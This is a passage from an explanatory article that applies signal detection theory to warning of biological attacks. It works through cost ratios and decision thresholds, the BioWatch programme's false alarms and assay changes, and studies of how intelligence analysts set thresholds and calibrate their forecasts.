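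The best point on the ROC plot is where the slope of the curve equals β. *CAD optimal operating point* credits this result to C. E. Metz, who published it in 1978. With a β of 10, the laboratory should keep loosening its cutoff as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least ten percentage points of hits.

### The same detector at four cost ratios

The next table applies the formula to the detector with a d′ of 2. One sample in 10,000 holds the pathogen, so a million samples contain 100 real threats.

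| Cost ratio | Action threshold | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 44 | 15,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 159,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | −1.15 | 98% | 56% | 98 | 560,000 |

A laboratory that regards a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm should accept that it will miss more than half of the threats. If it regards a miss as 100,000 times worse, it should set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them, even though it will then also raise an alarm over most harmless samples.

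The bottom row also casts doubt on the formula's assumption that every false alarm costs the same. The five-hundred-thousandth false alarm would probably cost far more than the first, because laboratories would run out of staff and the public would stop believing the warnings. The cost ratio therefore shrinks as false alarms multiply, and the true best criterion is stricter than −1.15. How much stricter depends on the response to each alarm, since retesting 560,000 samples would be expensive but carrying out 560,000 evacuations would be impossible.

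### When no threshold helps

The best criterion minimizes a detector's expected cost, but that cost can still be high. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a laboratory that never raised an alarm would miss all 100 threats in the million samples, at a cost of 100,000 units, where one unit is the cost of a false alarm. The table compares this cost with the costs of detectors of different sensitivity, each at its best criterion.

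| d′ | Best c | Hits | False alarms | Total cost | Saving over never alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 4 | 2,500 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 44 | 15,700 | 71,700 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 77 | 11,700 | 34,900 | 65% |

The detector with a d′ of 1 is almost worthless here. Its best setting is so strict that it catches only 4 threats in 100, and any looser setting adds more cost in false alarms than it saves in misses. At the neutral cutoff it would catch 69 threats but raise about 309,000 false alarms, for a total cost of about 339,000 units, more than three times the cost of having no detector.

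At a cost ratio of 100,000, the same weak detector fails in the opposite way. Always raising the alarm now has a much lower cost than never raising it, and the detector's best setting flags 96% of harmless samples. That setting reduces the cost by only about 1% compared with flagging everything. A weak detector's best setting is thus close to "never alarm" or "always alarm", and officials could have chosen either policy without buying the detector.

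The exception is a decision that is already finely balanced. When R is about 10,000, never alarming and always alarming cost the same, so even a little evidence helps in choosing between them, and the detector with a d′ of 1 saves 38%. Weak evidence can therefore be valuable if other information, such as an intelligence report, has already brought the decision close to this balance point.

Medical statisticians make the same comparison using net benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* defines it as the true positives per patient minus t/(1 − t) times the false positives per patient, where t is the action threshold. For the detector with a d′ of 2 and an R of 1,000, that is 44 hits minus 15.7 for the false alarms, or about 28 per million samples. Never alarming has a net benefit of 0, and always alarming has one of about −900. A classifier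 adds value only if it has a higher net benefit than both policies. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies this test to software that screens patients for opioid misuse.

### Several thresholds on one scale

Real warning systems have responses between staying silent and raising an alarm. A laboratory can run the sample again, call in staff and locate antibiotics, or ask the city to close a station. Each response has its own cost ratio, which is the harm it would prevent if the threat were real divided by what it would cost if the threat were not. Each therefore has its own action threshold, and all the thresholds lie on the same evidence scale.

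The table gives an example for a detector with a d′ of 3 and the same million samples. The cost ratios are invented.

| Response | Cost ratio | Action threshold | c | Real threats that trigger it | Harmless samples that trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 93 | 66,800 |
| Prepare | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.77 | 77 | 11,700 |
| Act | 100 | 1% | 1.54 | 49 | 1,200 |

If closing the station were the only response, the 51 threats below its threshold would get no response. With three thresholds, 44 of those 51 get at least a second look. Many harmless samples get a second look too, but the burden is small. Airports usually work this way too, and Landy notes that a false alarm from the scanner leads only to a more careful search of the suitcase.

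Steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed should have low thresholds, because the disruption ends once the doubt is resolved. If a post office holds a suspicious mailbag for six hours while a laboratory retests the powder, a false alarm delays the mail by six hours. But if a government culls a herd over a suspected infection, a negative result the next day doesn't bring the animals back. Officials should weigh the added burdens and benefits of each step against the next milder one. For example, preparing a response is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm beyond what checking again would prevent.

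A second test is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. Pauker and Kassirer expressed this as two further thresholds, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives from the action threshold and the test's accuracy. Suppose the retest detects 90% of real threats and has an H/F of 1,000, and the action threshold is 1%. Below a probability of about 1 in 99,000, even a positive retest would leave the probability under 1%, so there is no point in running it. Above about 9%, even a negative retest would leave the probability over 1%, so officials should act without waiting. The retest can change the decision only between these two values. Any expense or harm from the retest narrows this range, and so does delay, which can matter more when people who breathed in spores need antibiotics quickly.

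### How far people move the threshold

An instrument uses whatever cutoff its operators set, whereas people who judge evidence themselves tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 319 people recruited online. They saw two squares of white dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and judged which held more. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. To win the most points, participants should have shifted their criterion by about 0.7 towards the three-point side. The median shifts were between 0.19 and 0.30. Those medians imply, roughly, that people behaved as if the three-point side were worth about one and a half times as much as the other, rather than three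 times.

Participants came closer to the ideal shift when the researchers told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Their median shifts were between 0.55 and 0.75, and the ideal shifts were between 0.76 and 0.95. People thus underused information about costs much more than information about base rates, as earlier studies also found. Measured d′ also fell when participants moved away from the neutral point. The researchers attribute this to the shifted criterion varying from trial to trial.

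Qin found a similar shortfall in a task closer to a real warning. In one experiment, 558 people read 50 drought forecasts with probabilities from 20% to 80% and chose each time between a safe option and a risky one. The payoffs put the ideal action threshold at 25% for about half of the participants and at 50% for the rest. The thresholds people used averaged 34.5% and 43.7%, a difference of about 9 points instead of the ideal 25. Qin attributes this to a tendency to drift towards the middle of the scale.

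Changing the costs in Qin's experiment did not change how likely people said a drought was, or how well they told droughts from normal conditions. This suggests that an organization can ask its analysts for a probability and let a formula apply the action threshold. The analysts' probabilities would still need checking, since Qin's participants put the chance of drought at about 40% on average, while droughts occurred in 36% of trials.

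The shortfall is greatest when the evidence is weakest. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that people's criteria moved further from the ideal as the images became fainter, equally for participants with and without autism. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested people who had almost no usable evidence. They asked 112 students to study pictures of "suspicious" people and then pick them out on a simulated security patrol, but the computer-generated figures looked so alike that d′ was only about 0.13. On some patrols, flagging a person led to questioning and a search, and the instructions stressed that nobody suspicious should get away. On others, it led to pursuit and probable injury, and the instructions stressed protecting the innocent.

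Because the evidence was so poor, the students should have flagged almost everyone on the questioning patrols and almost nobody on the pursuit patrols. Without feedback, they missed 31% of the suspicious people on the questioning patrols and flagged 39% of the innocent ones on the pursuit patrols. Telling them after each answer whether they were right reduced most of these errors but increased misses on the questioning patrols by about 10 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the feedback taught students that only 30% of the people were suspicious, which made them more reluctant to flag anyone.

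Students still fell far short of the best criterion when money was at stake. In a second experiment, each correct answer earned 10 cents and, in some blocks, a miss cost 20 cents while a false alarm cost nothing. Half of the figures were suspicious. By the formula, the best criterion was about −7.5, in effect flagging everyone, but the students' average criteria were between −0.5 and −1. Kantner and colleagues conclude that people are unwilling to ignore evidence even when they can see that it is nearly useless, an explanation that Green and Swets had suggested in 1966. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* offers another explanation, that people give distorted weights to the probabilities and rewards.

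The participants were students and online volunteers playing for points or small sums, with cost ratios of about 3. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a cost ratio of 10,000 and a real epidemic. But Landy cites evidence that people are poor at choosing a criterion when signals are very rare or very common, and signals are very rare for anyone watching for biological attacks.

### When nobody agrees on the cost of a catastrophe

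One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the cost ratio it needs, because people differ over how to weigh an epidemic's deaths against money, panic and lost liberty. Even in ordinary medicine, where doctors see the same diseases repeatedly, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on how to determine the therapeutic threshold.

Officials only need to know whether the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is above or below a threshold, which they can calculate from the probability that the alarm is real. An alarm with a 0.7% chance of being real has odds of 1 to 137, so closing the station is justified if a miss costs more than 137 times as much as a false alarm. Suppose that a closure costs $2 million and that officials value a prevented death at $10 million. They should then close the station if acting on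 a real alarm would save more than 27 people. An official who cannot say whether it would save 500 people or 50,000 can still make the decision, because both numbers are above 27.

The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the judgment it implies. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, implicitly judges a missed cancer to be four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The sensor network's cutoff has a likelihood ratio of about 6,250, and 1 filter in 11 million carries the pathogen. That cutoff is likewise the best one only if a missed attack is about 1,750 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure is higher than 137 because it applies to a filter that barely clears the cutoff, whereas 137 comes from the average alarm. Officials who have never discussed how bad a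 miss would be can ask whether they accept this ratio.

Even when the flip point is stated, two officials who agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may still disagree about closing the station, because the flip point depends on the base rate. If the annual chance of an attack is 0.3%, the same alarm justifies closure only when a miss is at least 910 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.005%, the figure is about 55,000. If a missed attack were treated as infinitely bad, the formula would put the criterion at minus infinity and the network would have to sound the alarm over every filter, every day, so anyone who rejects that policy has accepted a finite ratio.

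Disagreement over the cost ratio also matters less when the detector is more sensitive. The formula divides by d′, so a tenfold difference in the ratio moves the best criterion by 1.15 for a detector with a d′ of 2 but by only 0.46 for one with a d′ of 5. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an official who puts the ratio at 1,000 would run the weaker detector at a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 1.6%, while one who puts it at 100,000 would run it at 98% and 56%. With the better detector, the first official would choose a hit rate of 97.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.15%, and the second would choose 99.8% and 2.1%.

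## BioWatch: a stricter cutoff and better assays

BioWatch is a real counterpart to the hypothetical network of 600 air samplers. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2003 to give early warning of a biological attack. Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch laboratories raised 149 alarms, and investigators linked none of them to an attack. The alarms stopped after DHS tightened the cutoff and changed the tests, both within about 16 months. Both changes reduce false alarms, so the number of alarms alone cannot show which one stopped them.

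### From air filter to alarm

A BioWatch collector draws about 100 litres of air a minute through a filter, according to *Current Quality Assurance (QA) Approach* (Isbell, 2018), a paper by the programme's quality assurance contractor. Field staff usually collect the filter once a day and take it to a public health laboratory, which breaks open any cells on it and extracts their DNA. *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, lists up to 24 hours for sampling, 4 for transport and 8 for analysis, so an alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the collector captures the agent.

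The laboratory searches the DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch. In each cycle, heat separates the two strands and an enzyme builds a new partner for each, roughly doubling the number of copies. Thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion, and 40 into about a trillion. If the sample doesn't contain the chosen stretch, the reaction should have nothing to copy.

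The instrument records the cycle at which there are enough copies to detect, known as the cycle threshold or Ct. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so a sample with ten times as much target DNA has a Ct about 3.3 cycles lower. Ct serves the same purpose as the laboratory's match score in the mail room example, except that a lower Ct is stronger evidence.

The Ct cutoff is the last cycle at which the laboratory accepts a result as positive, so lowering it makes the criterion stricter. If a laboratory moved the cutoff from 40 to 37, for example, a sample would need eight times as much target DNA to count as positive. Late cycles produce more false alarms because PCR sometimes copies DNA from the wrong organism, and after enough doublings those copies are detected. GAO says a lower cutoff reduces "sensitivity" and increases "specificity", but it uses both words in the medical sense, and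 d′ stays the same.

BioWatch laboratories use PCR in two steps. In screening, they run one assay for each agent, and according to Isbell, samples with any Ct below 40 go on to verification. Some laboratories screen filters in pools of two or three to save work. Mixing a sample with equal parts of two clean ones cuts its DNA concentration to a third and delays its Ct by about 1.6 cycles. Pooling therefore makes screening slightly stricter. Verification tests for at least three other stretches of the agent's DNA, and for most agents three must react.

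If they do, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and a committee of local health officials and emergency services works out with DHS whether the public is in danger. The procedure for weaker evidence is less clear. In 2005, air samples from the National Mall in Washington showed signs of one of the agents but did not fully meet the criteria for an actionable result. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011), local officials heard about it four or five days later, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rather than DHS.

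### 149 alarms and no attack

All 149 actionable results came from the assays for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which cause brucellosis and tularemia. Most came from the *Francisella* assays, and GAO reports that experts attribute these to a "near-neighbour", a close relative that lives in the environment and does not cause disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to measure how common such relatives were in city air.

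If BioWatch had analysed 219,000 filters a year, like the hypothetical network, its laboratories would have processed about 2.6 million over the 12 years, although the programme was smaller at first. Those 149 results would then amount to roughly one false alarm per 18,000 filters. That rate would be very good in most laboratory settings, but here it meant an average of one false alarm a month when there was no attack to detect.

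The National Academies committee also put the number of samples in the millions. In 2011 it counted only "a few dozen" actionable results, whereas GAO's yearly figures add up to 130 by the end of 2010. The counts may differ because DHS defines an actionable result by collector, so a patch of harmless bacteria that drifts across several collectors could be counted as one incident or as several results.

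### What counts as the signal

DHS told the committee that the actionable results were not false positives, because the assays had detected the DNA they were meant to detect. The committee answered that the results were false positives from an operational perspective, because no attack had taken place. Each was right by its own definition, since DHS took the signal to be the DNA and the committee took it to be an attack. The table adds a third definition, the pathogen itself.

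| Definition of the signal | Alarm from a harmless relative | Alarm from the pathogen living naturally nearby | What would reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target stretch of DNA | Hit | Hit | Cleaner PCR |
| The pathogen | False alarm | Hit | Assays that separate the species |
| An attack | False alarm | False alarm | Evidence from beyond the filter |

DHS's definition is right for checking the chemistry, but DHS built BioWatch to warn of attacks. A city deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether an attack has happened. By that standard, all 149 were false alarms. Even a perfect assay would not remove every false alarm, because several of the agents occur naturally in soil or water.

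The committee advised against using the amount of DNA on the filter to tell an attack from the natural background. The infectious dose of some agents is not well known, and a trace at one collector could come from a much larger quantity elsewhere or from an attack that failed. This is also an argument against a strict Ct cutoff, because it discards the faint results.

### Four changes between 2008 and 2012

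GAO lists the yearly number of actionable results and dates the changes that may have affected them.

| Year | Actionable results | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | |
| 2004 | 19 | |
| 2005 | 4 | |
| 2006 | 9 | |
| 2007 | 31 | |
| 2008 | 16 | March: *Brucella* assays dropped |
| 2009 | 20 | |
| 2010 | 23 | |
| 2011 | 14 | August: stricter Ct cutoff; November: new screening assays begin |
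| 2012 | 5 | December: new screening assays complete; new *Francisella* assays |
| 2013 | 0 | |
| 2014 | 0 | |

In March 2008, BioWatch stopped testing for *Brucella* because CDC had moved it to a lower category of threat. This did not change the cutoff or the quality of the evidence for the other agents. For *Brucella*, it had the same effect as an infinitely strict criterion, with no more false alarms and no chance of detecting an attack. Dropping *Brucella* also cannot explain the later decline in alarms, because every alarm from 2009 onwards must have come from the *Francisella* assays, and these alarms were still increasing in 2010.

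The stricter Ct cutoff of August 2011 changed the criterion. Laboratories needed more target DNA to accept a result, whether the DNA came from the pathogen or a harmless relative. The change would have lost very few hits if the harmless relatives mostly registered at late cycles and an attack would register at early ones, but it could have lost many if an attack left only a trace on the nearest filter.

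Between November 2011 and December 2012, BioWatch replaced its screening assays. Until then it had used CDC's assays for both screening and verification. The new screening assays came from the Department of Defense and detected different stretches of the agents' DNA, so a harmless relative that shared one set might lack the other. This gave the laboratories more evidence to tell an agent from its relative, which should have increased d′. It probably also made the criterion stricter, because real pathogen samples now had to match both sets.

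Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose the old procedure flags 95% of pathogen samples and 10% of samples containing a harmless relative, which gives a d′ of 2.9. The laboratory then adds a new assay with the same two rates and errors independent of the old procedure's, and raises an alarm only when both are positive. The hit rate falls to 90% and the false alarm rate to 1%, so d′ rises to 3.6 and c moves from −0.2 to 0.5. Tightening the old procedure's cutoff could also have reduced false alarms to 1%, but the hit rate would then have dropped to 73%.

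The last change, in December 2012, was most clearly aimed at sensitivity. BioWatch added verification assays that distinguish *Francisella* species that cause disease from those that don't. Laboratories run them whenever screening is positive for *Francisella*. These assays use a genetic difference between the pathogen and its relatives, whereas a stricter cutoff requires more of the same DNA.

### Why the record cannot apportion the credit

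BioWatch had no actionable results in 2013 or 2014. From 2003 to 2011 it averaged 16 a year, so two years without any are very unlikely to be luck. With no alarms from about 438,000 filters, the false alarm rate was probably below 1 in 146,000, less than a tenth of the earlier rate.

The yearly figures cannot show how much of the decline came from the cutoff and how much from the assays. The changes overlapped, and the 2011 count mixes seven months under the old cutoff with five under the new one. The earlier counts also varied too much for a steady rate. If alarms had arrived independently at 16 a year, nearly all years would have had between 8 and 24, but 2005 had 4 and 2007 had 31. Nobody has explained this variation, and GAO did not test how much of the later decline the changes caused.

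Even monthly figures would leave the main question open, because they would count only false alarms. A stricter cutoff raises the risk of missing an attack, and there were no known attacks from which to measure that risk. One way to separate the effects of the cutoff and the assays would be to run the same stored samples, some with harmless relatives of the pathogens and some with added pathogen DNA, through the old and new assays at both cutoffs. This would give the rates of false alarms and missed detections for each combination.

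The zeros may not last, either. GAO cites a 2015 National Academies report warning that there is no permanent solution to false positives in PCR systems, because bacteria evolve and new close relatives of the target species keep appearing. The report recommended regularly testing the assays against updated panels of these relatives. GAO's count ends in 2014, two years after the last change.

### Why nobody knows the hit rate

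DHS cannot test BioWatch by releasing live anthrax over a city, so it has relied on partial tests. GAO examined the four most important, and only one covered every step from sampling the air to producing a result. In that 2013 test, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, released killed versions of four of the five agents into a chamber with a collector. It used killed agents because no existing chamber could safely hold live agents, the collector and the measuring equipment together. The air in the chamber lacked the smoke, dust and pollutants of a city, any of which can interfere with the test. The trial also did not check whether the material decays during a day on the filter.

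The other three tests each covered one part of the process: washing the filter and extracting the DNA, collecting particles, and the PCR assays themselves. Good results on each part do not guarantee that the whole system works well, because material can be lost between steps. An outdoor trial showed that the system could detect a harmless stand-in for one agent. But the stand-in required a different PCR assay from the real agent, and the testers did not vary the concentration systematically, so the trial could not show the lowest concentration of the agent that the system would detect.

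The programme does check its laboratories constantly. According to Isbell, it had tested more than 45,000 quality assurance samples by 2017, many of them pieces of old city filters with killed agents or copied DNA added. These samples include real urban dirt, which the chamber lacked. But the samples are introduced at the laboratory, and each material is added at a single level that the laboratories can consistently detect. Testing them can show that a laboratory has started to make mistakes, but not how much agent a collector would catch in an attack.

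The choice of stand-in can also distort the measured hit rate. When killed agents became unavailable, the programme turned to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that carry the target stretches, and fully adopted them in January 2016. Laboratories then missed more samples than they should have. The programme concluded that the material was the cause, because one set of plasmids came in a linear form that was unsuitable for adding to filters. In January 2017 it switched to *E. coli* bacteria carrying the DNA.

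Even with a perfect laboratory hit rate, the network would miss attacks in which the cloud never reaches a collector. If the cloud reaches a collector in 60% of attacks, and the collector and laboratory detect the agent in 90% of those, the network detects 54% of attacks. How often the cloud reaches a collector depends on the wind, the place of release and the position of the collectors, so DHS has to estimate it with computer models.

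DHS says the network can detect any attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that DHS had never set the technical requirements needed to test this claim, such as the faintest cloud a collector must detect and how reliably it must do so. GAO also found that none of the modelling studies combined the results of the four tests with the real positions of the collectors. Some modelled hypothetical networks with ideally placed collectors. The studies DHS used to place the real collectors relied on a 2004 test and only one agent.

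DHS disputed this in its reply, saying that its models used measured values for every component and that its "fraction of population covered" measure already linked the tests to the size of attacks. This measure gives more weight to attacks that infect more people, which suits a public health programme but can hide many misses. If planners simulated ten attacks, one infecting a million people and nine infecting 20,000 each, a network that detected only the largest would score 85%, although it missed nine attacks above the 10,000 mark.

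The size of release that would cause 10,000 casualties is uncertain, because estimates of the infectious dose of anthrax come from experiments on other primates. If anthrax is more infectious than the models assume, a smaller release could cause 10,000 casualties, and BioWatch would be less likely to detect it. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to set performance requirements, but according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), the recommendation was still open more than five years later.

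### Attempts to replace BioWatch

DHS has tried several times to build a faster system. The first attempt was a "laboratory in a box" that would collect and analyse air automatically in under six hours. DHS cancelled it in April 2014, judging that the advantages did not justify the cost, and cancelled a more modest upgrade in September 2018 for similar reasons.

Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which began in 2019, was meant to replace BioWatch. Sensors would monitor the air continuously, and an algorithm trained on the normal background would flag anything unusual. An alert would trigger a quick on-site test, followed by laboratory PCR. But the sensors react to pollen, soil and diesel exhaust as well as to pathogens, and GAO noted that nobody had used such algorithms for biological detection in a civilian city. It was too early to tell whether they would reduce false alarms.

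DHS later suspended BD21 until it had assessed the capabilities it needed, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. A bipartisan commission called BioWatch a failure and BD21 failed or failing, Defense Daily reported in *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*.

Opinions differ on why the replacement efforts failed. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026), a long-time observer of American biodefence, quotes a *New York Times* article that blames a lack of funding. He agrees that Congress held DHS back but adds that DHS lacked the means to test what industry offered. He also suggests that nobody wanted to close a flawed system that might one day detect a real attack. That reluctance reflects a judgment about the harm of missing an attack, which DHS can't check because it doesn't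 know the system's hit rate.

### BioWatch in 2026

BioWatch is still running and is now part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, within DHS. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) describes more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, covering about a third of the US population. It offers state and local bodies an expected $35 million in up to 40 awards, for work from August 2026 to July 2031. The money pays mainly for collecting filters and, in some places, for laboratory work, so the total is not comparable with the $87 million annual budget that GAO reported for the whole programme in 2015.

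The network is also growing. St. Charles County, Missouri, on the upwind side of St. Louis, is adding at least three collectors. The existing ones would detect a cloud only after it had crossed the county. New collectors can detect attacks that the old ones would miss, even with the same assays and cutoff, but they also produce more filters and so more chances of a false alarm.

DHS will judge the grant recipients on measures such as the share of time that collectors are working and the share of filters that arrive on schedule. None of the listed measures concerns the probability of detecting an attack. The measures are reasonable for the crews who collect the filters, but they will not resolve the doubts GAO raised in 2015 about whether BioWatch can detect an attack.

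Elsewhere in DHS, the research branch is testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). It has also offered nearly $1 million in prizes for algorithms that can pick out threats from the mixed DNA in environmental samples, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). The contest ends with a blinded test on samples whose contents the judges know, so they can count both misses and false alarms.

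## How errors move analysts' thresholds and the public's response

DHS changed BioWatch's threshold deliberately by setting a new Ct cutoff. Intelligence analysts also have thresholds, but these are unwritten and can move after a public failure without anyone choosing to move them. The people who receive warnings may also pay less attention after a run of false alarms.

### The beta-shift cycle

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how blame could move an agency's threshold. After the agency misses a threat, critics ask how it could have overlooked the signs. It starts to warn on weaker evidence and eventually raises a false alarm. Critics then accuse it of crying wolf, so it demands stronger evidence, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this the beta-shift cycle, after β, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff.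 The agency does not get better at telling threats from harmless events during the cycle.

They illustrate it with two forecasters who must predict which authoritarian regimes are unstable. Both read the evidence equally well, but critics have attacked them for different errors. Forecaster A will accept many misses to avoid one false alarm, and Forecaster B will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, so they are at different points on the same ROC curve.

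Tetlock and Mellers give no figures for the two forecasters, but the standard model can produce some. Suppose each forecaster has a d′ of 1.5 and judges 100 unstable regimes and 100 stable ones. The last two rows show what happens if better methods raise d′ to 2.5 and each forecaster weighs the two errors as before.

| Forecaster | d′ | c | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
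| A, wary of false alarms | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 11 |
| B, wary of misses | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89 | 11 | 40 |
| A with better methods | 2.5 | 0.3 | 83 | 17 | 6 |
| B with better methods | 2.5 | −0.3 | 94 | 6 | 17 |

An agency that switches from behaving like A to behaving like B after an embarrassing miss will have 29 fewer misses and 29 more false alarms. Better methods would reduce both errors for both forecasters, so people who disagree about which error is worse could still agree to fund them. Tetlock and Mellers draw a higher curve to make this point, but they stress that their curves are "purely speculative". Nobody knows which curve American intelligence agencies are on, or how much they could improve.

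Critics judge a forecast after they know the outcome, when people tend to exaggerate how predictable an event was and to judge decisions more by their results than by the reasoning behind them. An agency can protect itself by writing forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means a chance of one in ten or seven in ten. McClelland searched several years of unclassified American intelligence estimates and found that their writers seldom used the official probability words and often used "could". Without a probability, nobody can calculate d′ or the threshold.

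McClelland also suspects that publicized errors move thresholds. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, tracked an Iraqi jet but did not treat it as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. His other example is the missed attacks of September 11, 2001, followed by the false alarm over Iraqi weapons. These pairs are weak evidence because a detector with a fixed threshold can make both kinds of error in any order, and the two ships had different crews in different situations.

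If McClelland is right, blame may also push parts of the same intelligence community in opposite directions. He argues that terrorism analysts learned to fear missing a threat above all, while analysts of weapons of mass destruction learned from Iraq to fear exaggerating one. A suspected plot to spread a pathogen concerns both groups, so they might respond differently to the same evidence.

### How accurate are analysts' forecasts?

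Researchers score forecasts on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, their word for sensitivity, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Calibration means that events happen as often as forecast, so that 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. A forecaster who gives every event the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The criterion applies only when someone uses a probability to decide whether to warn.

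Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit, covering March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, and subject experts later checked the outcomes. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

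Discrimination was very good, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2 in the standard model. Senior analysts (area 0.951, d′ about 2.3) did better than junior ones (area 0.909, d′ about 1.9).

The analysts' calibration was good too, but they were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Their probabilities were off by 12.7 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes reduced the average error to 4.2 points by raising the odds in every forecast to the power 2.2, which turns a stated 10% into about 1% and a stated 90% into about 99%. The correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it improves calibration without affecting discrimination.

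A calibration error can still act like a change of criterion. Suppose an official acts whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 5%. If an analyst, like the Canadians, says 10% for events that happen about 1% of the time, the official will act on cases that should have fallen below the threshold, even though neither has chosen a looser criterion.

Analysts were more underconfident when questions were harder and when they mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes interpret this as professional caution. Fear of blame might also explain it, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

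In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) argue that many of the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, and 96% concerned events less than a year away. The experts also rated the questions' difficulty after the outcomes were known, when a question can look easier than it was. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose wording they could convert into numbers. They again found very good discrimination and calibration, with underconfidence. They found no evidence that easy topics explained the result, since the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest.

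For biological threats, the bigger limitation is that the events in the 2014 study were not rare. The statistics Mandel and Barnes report imply that either 40% or 60% of them happened. A d′ of 2.2 would be far too low for a threat with a base rate of one in a million, and the study cannot show whether analysts do better or worse on such threats.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

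Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias. He collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, in 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and 73% were serving in the armed forces. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, but 2,546 judgements were forecasts.

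When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The officials were poorly calibrated, but Friedman notes that they had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, because statements they gave higher probabilities were true more often.

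He scored their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the truth (1 for true and 0 for false), so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. Moving every answer towards 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

Friedman also found that officials leaned towards false positives, meaning they tended to believe that false statements were true. To rule out the effect of the wording, he randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of each question. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was over 100% for 244 questions.

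This result concerns the criterion more than calibration or discrimination. Officials judged a claim about five percentage points more likely because it was the one they were shown. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what they read. An analyst asked for the chance that an outbreak is an attack could make the same error. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations together, which here would be an attack, a natural outbreak and a laboratory accident.

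His figures should not be applied directly to rare threats, because one version in each pair of opposite questions is almost always true, which makes the base rate about 50%. Of the statements given a 10% chance, 32% were true, but that does not mean a third of the biological threats that analysts consider unlikely will prove real.

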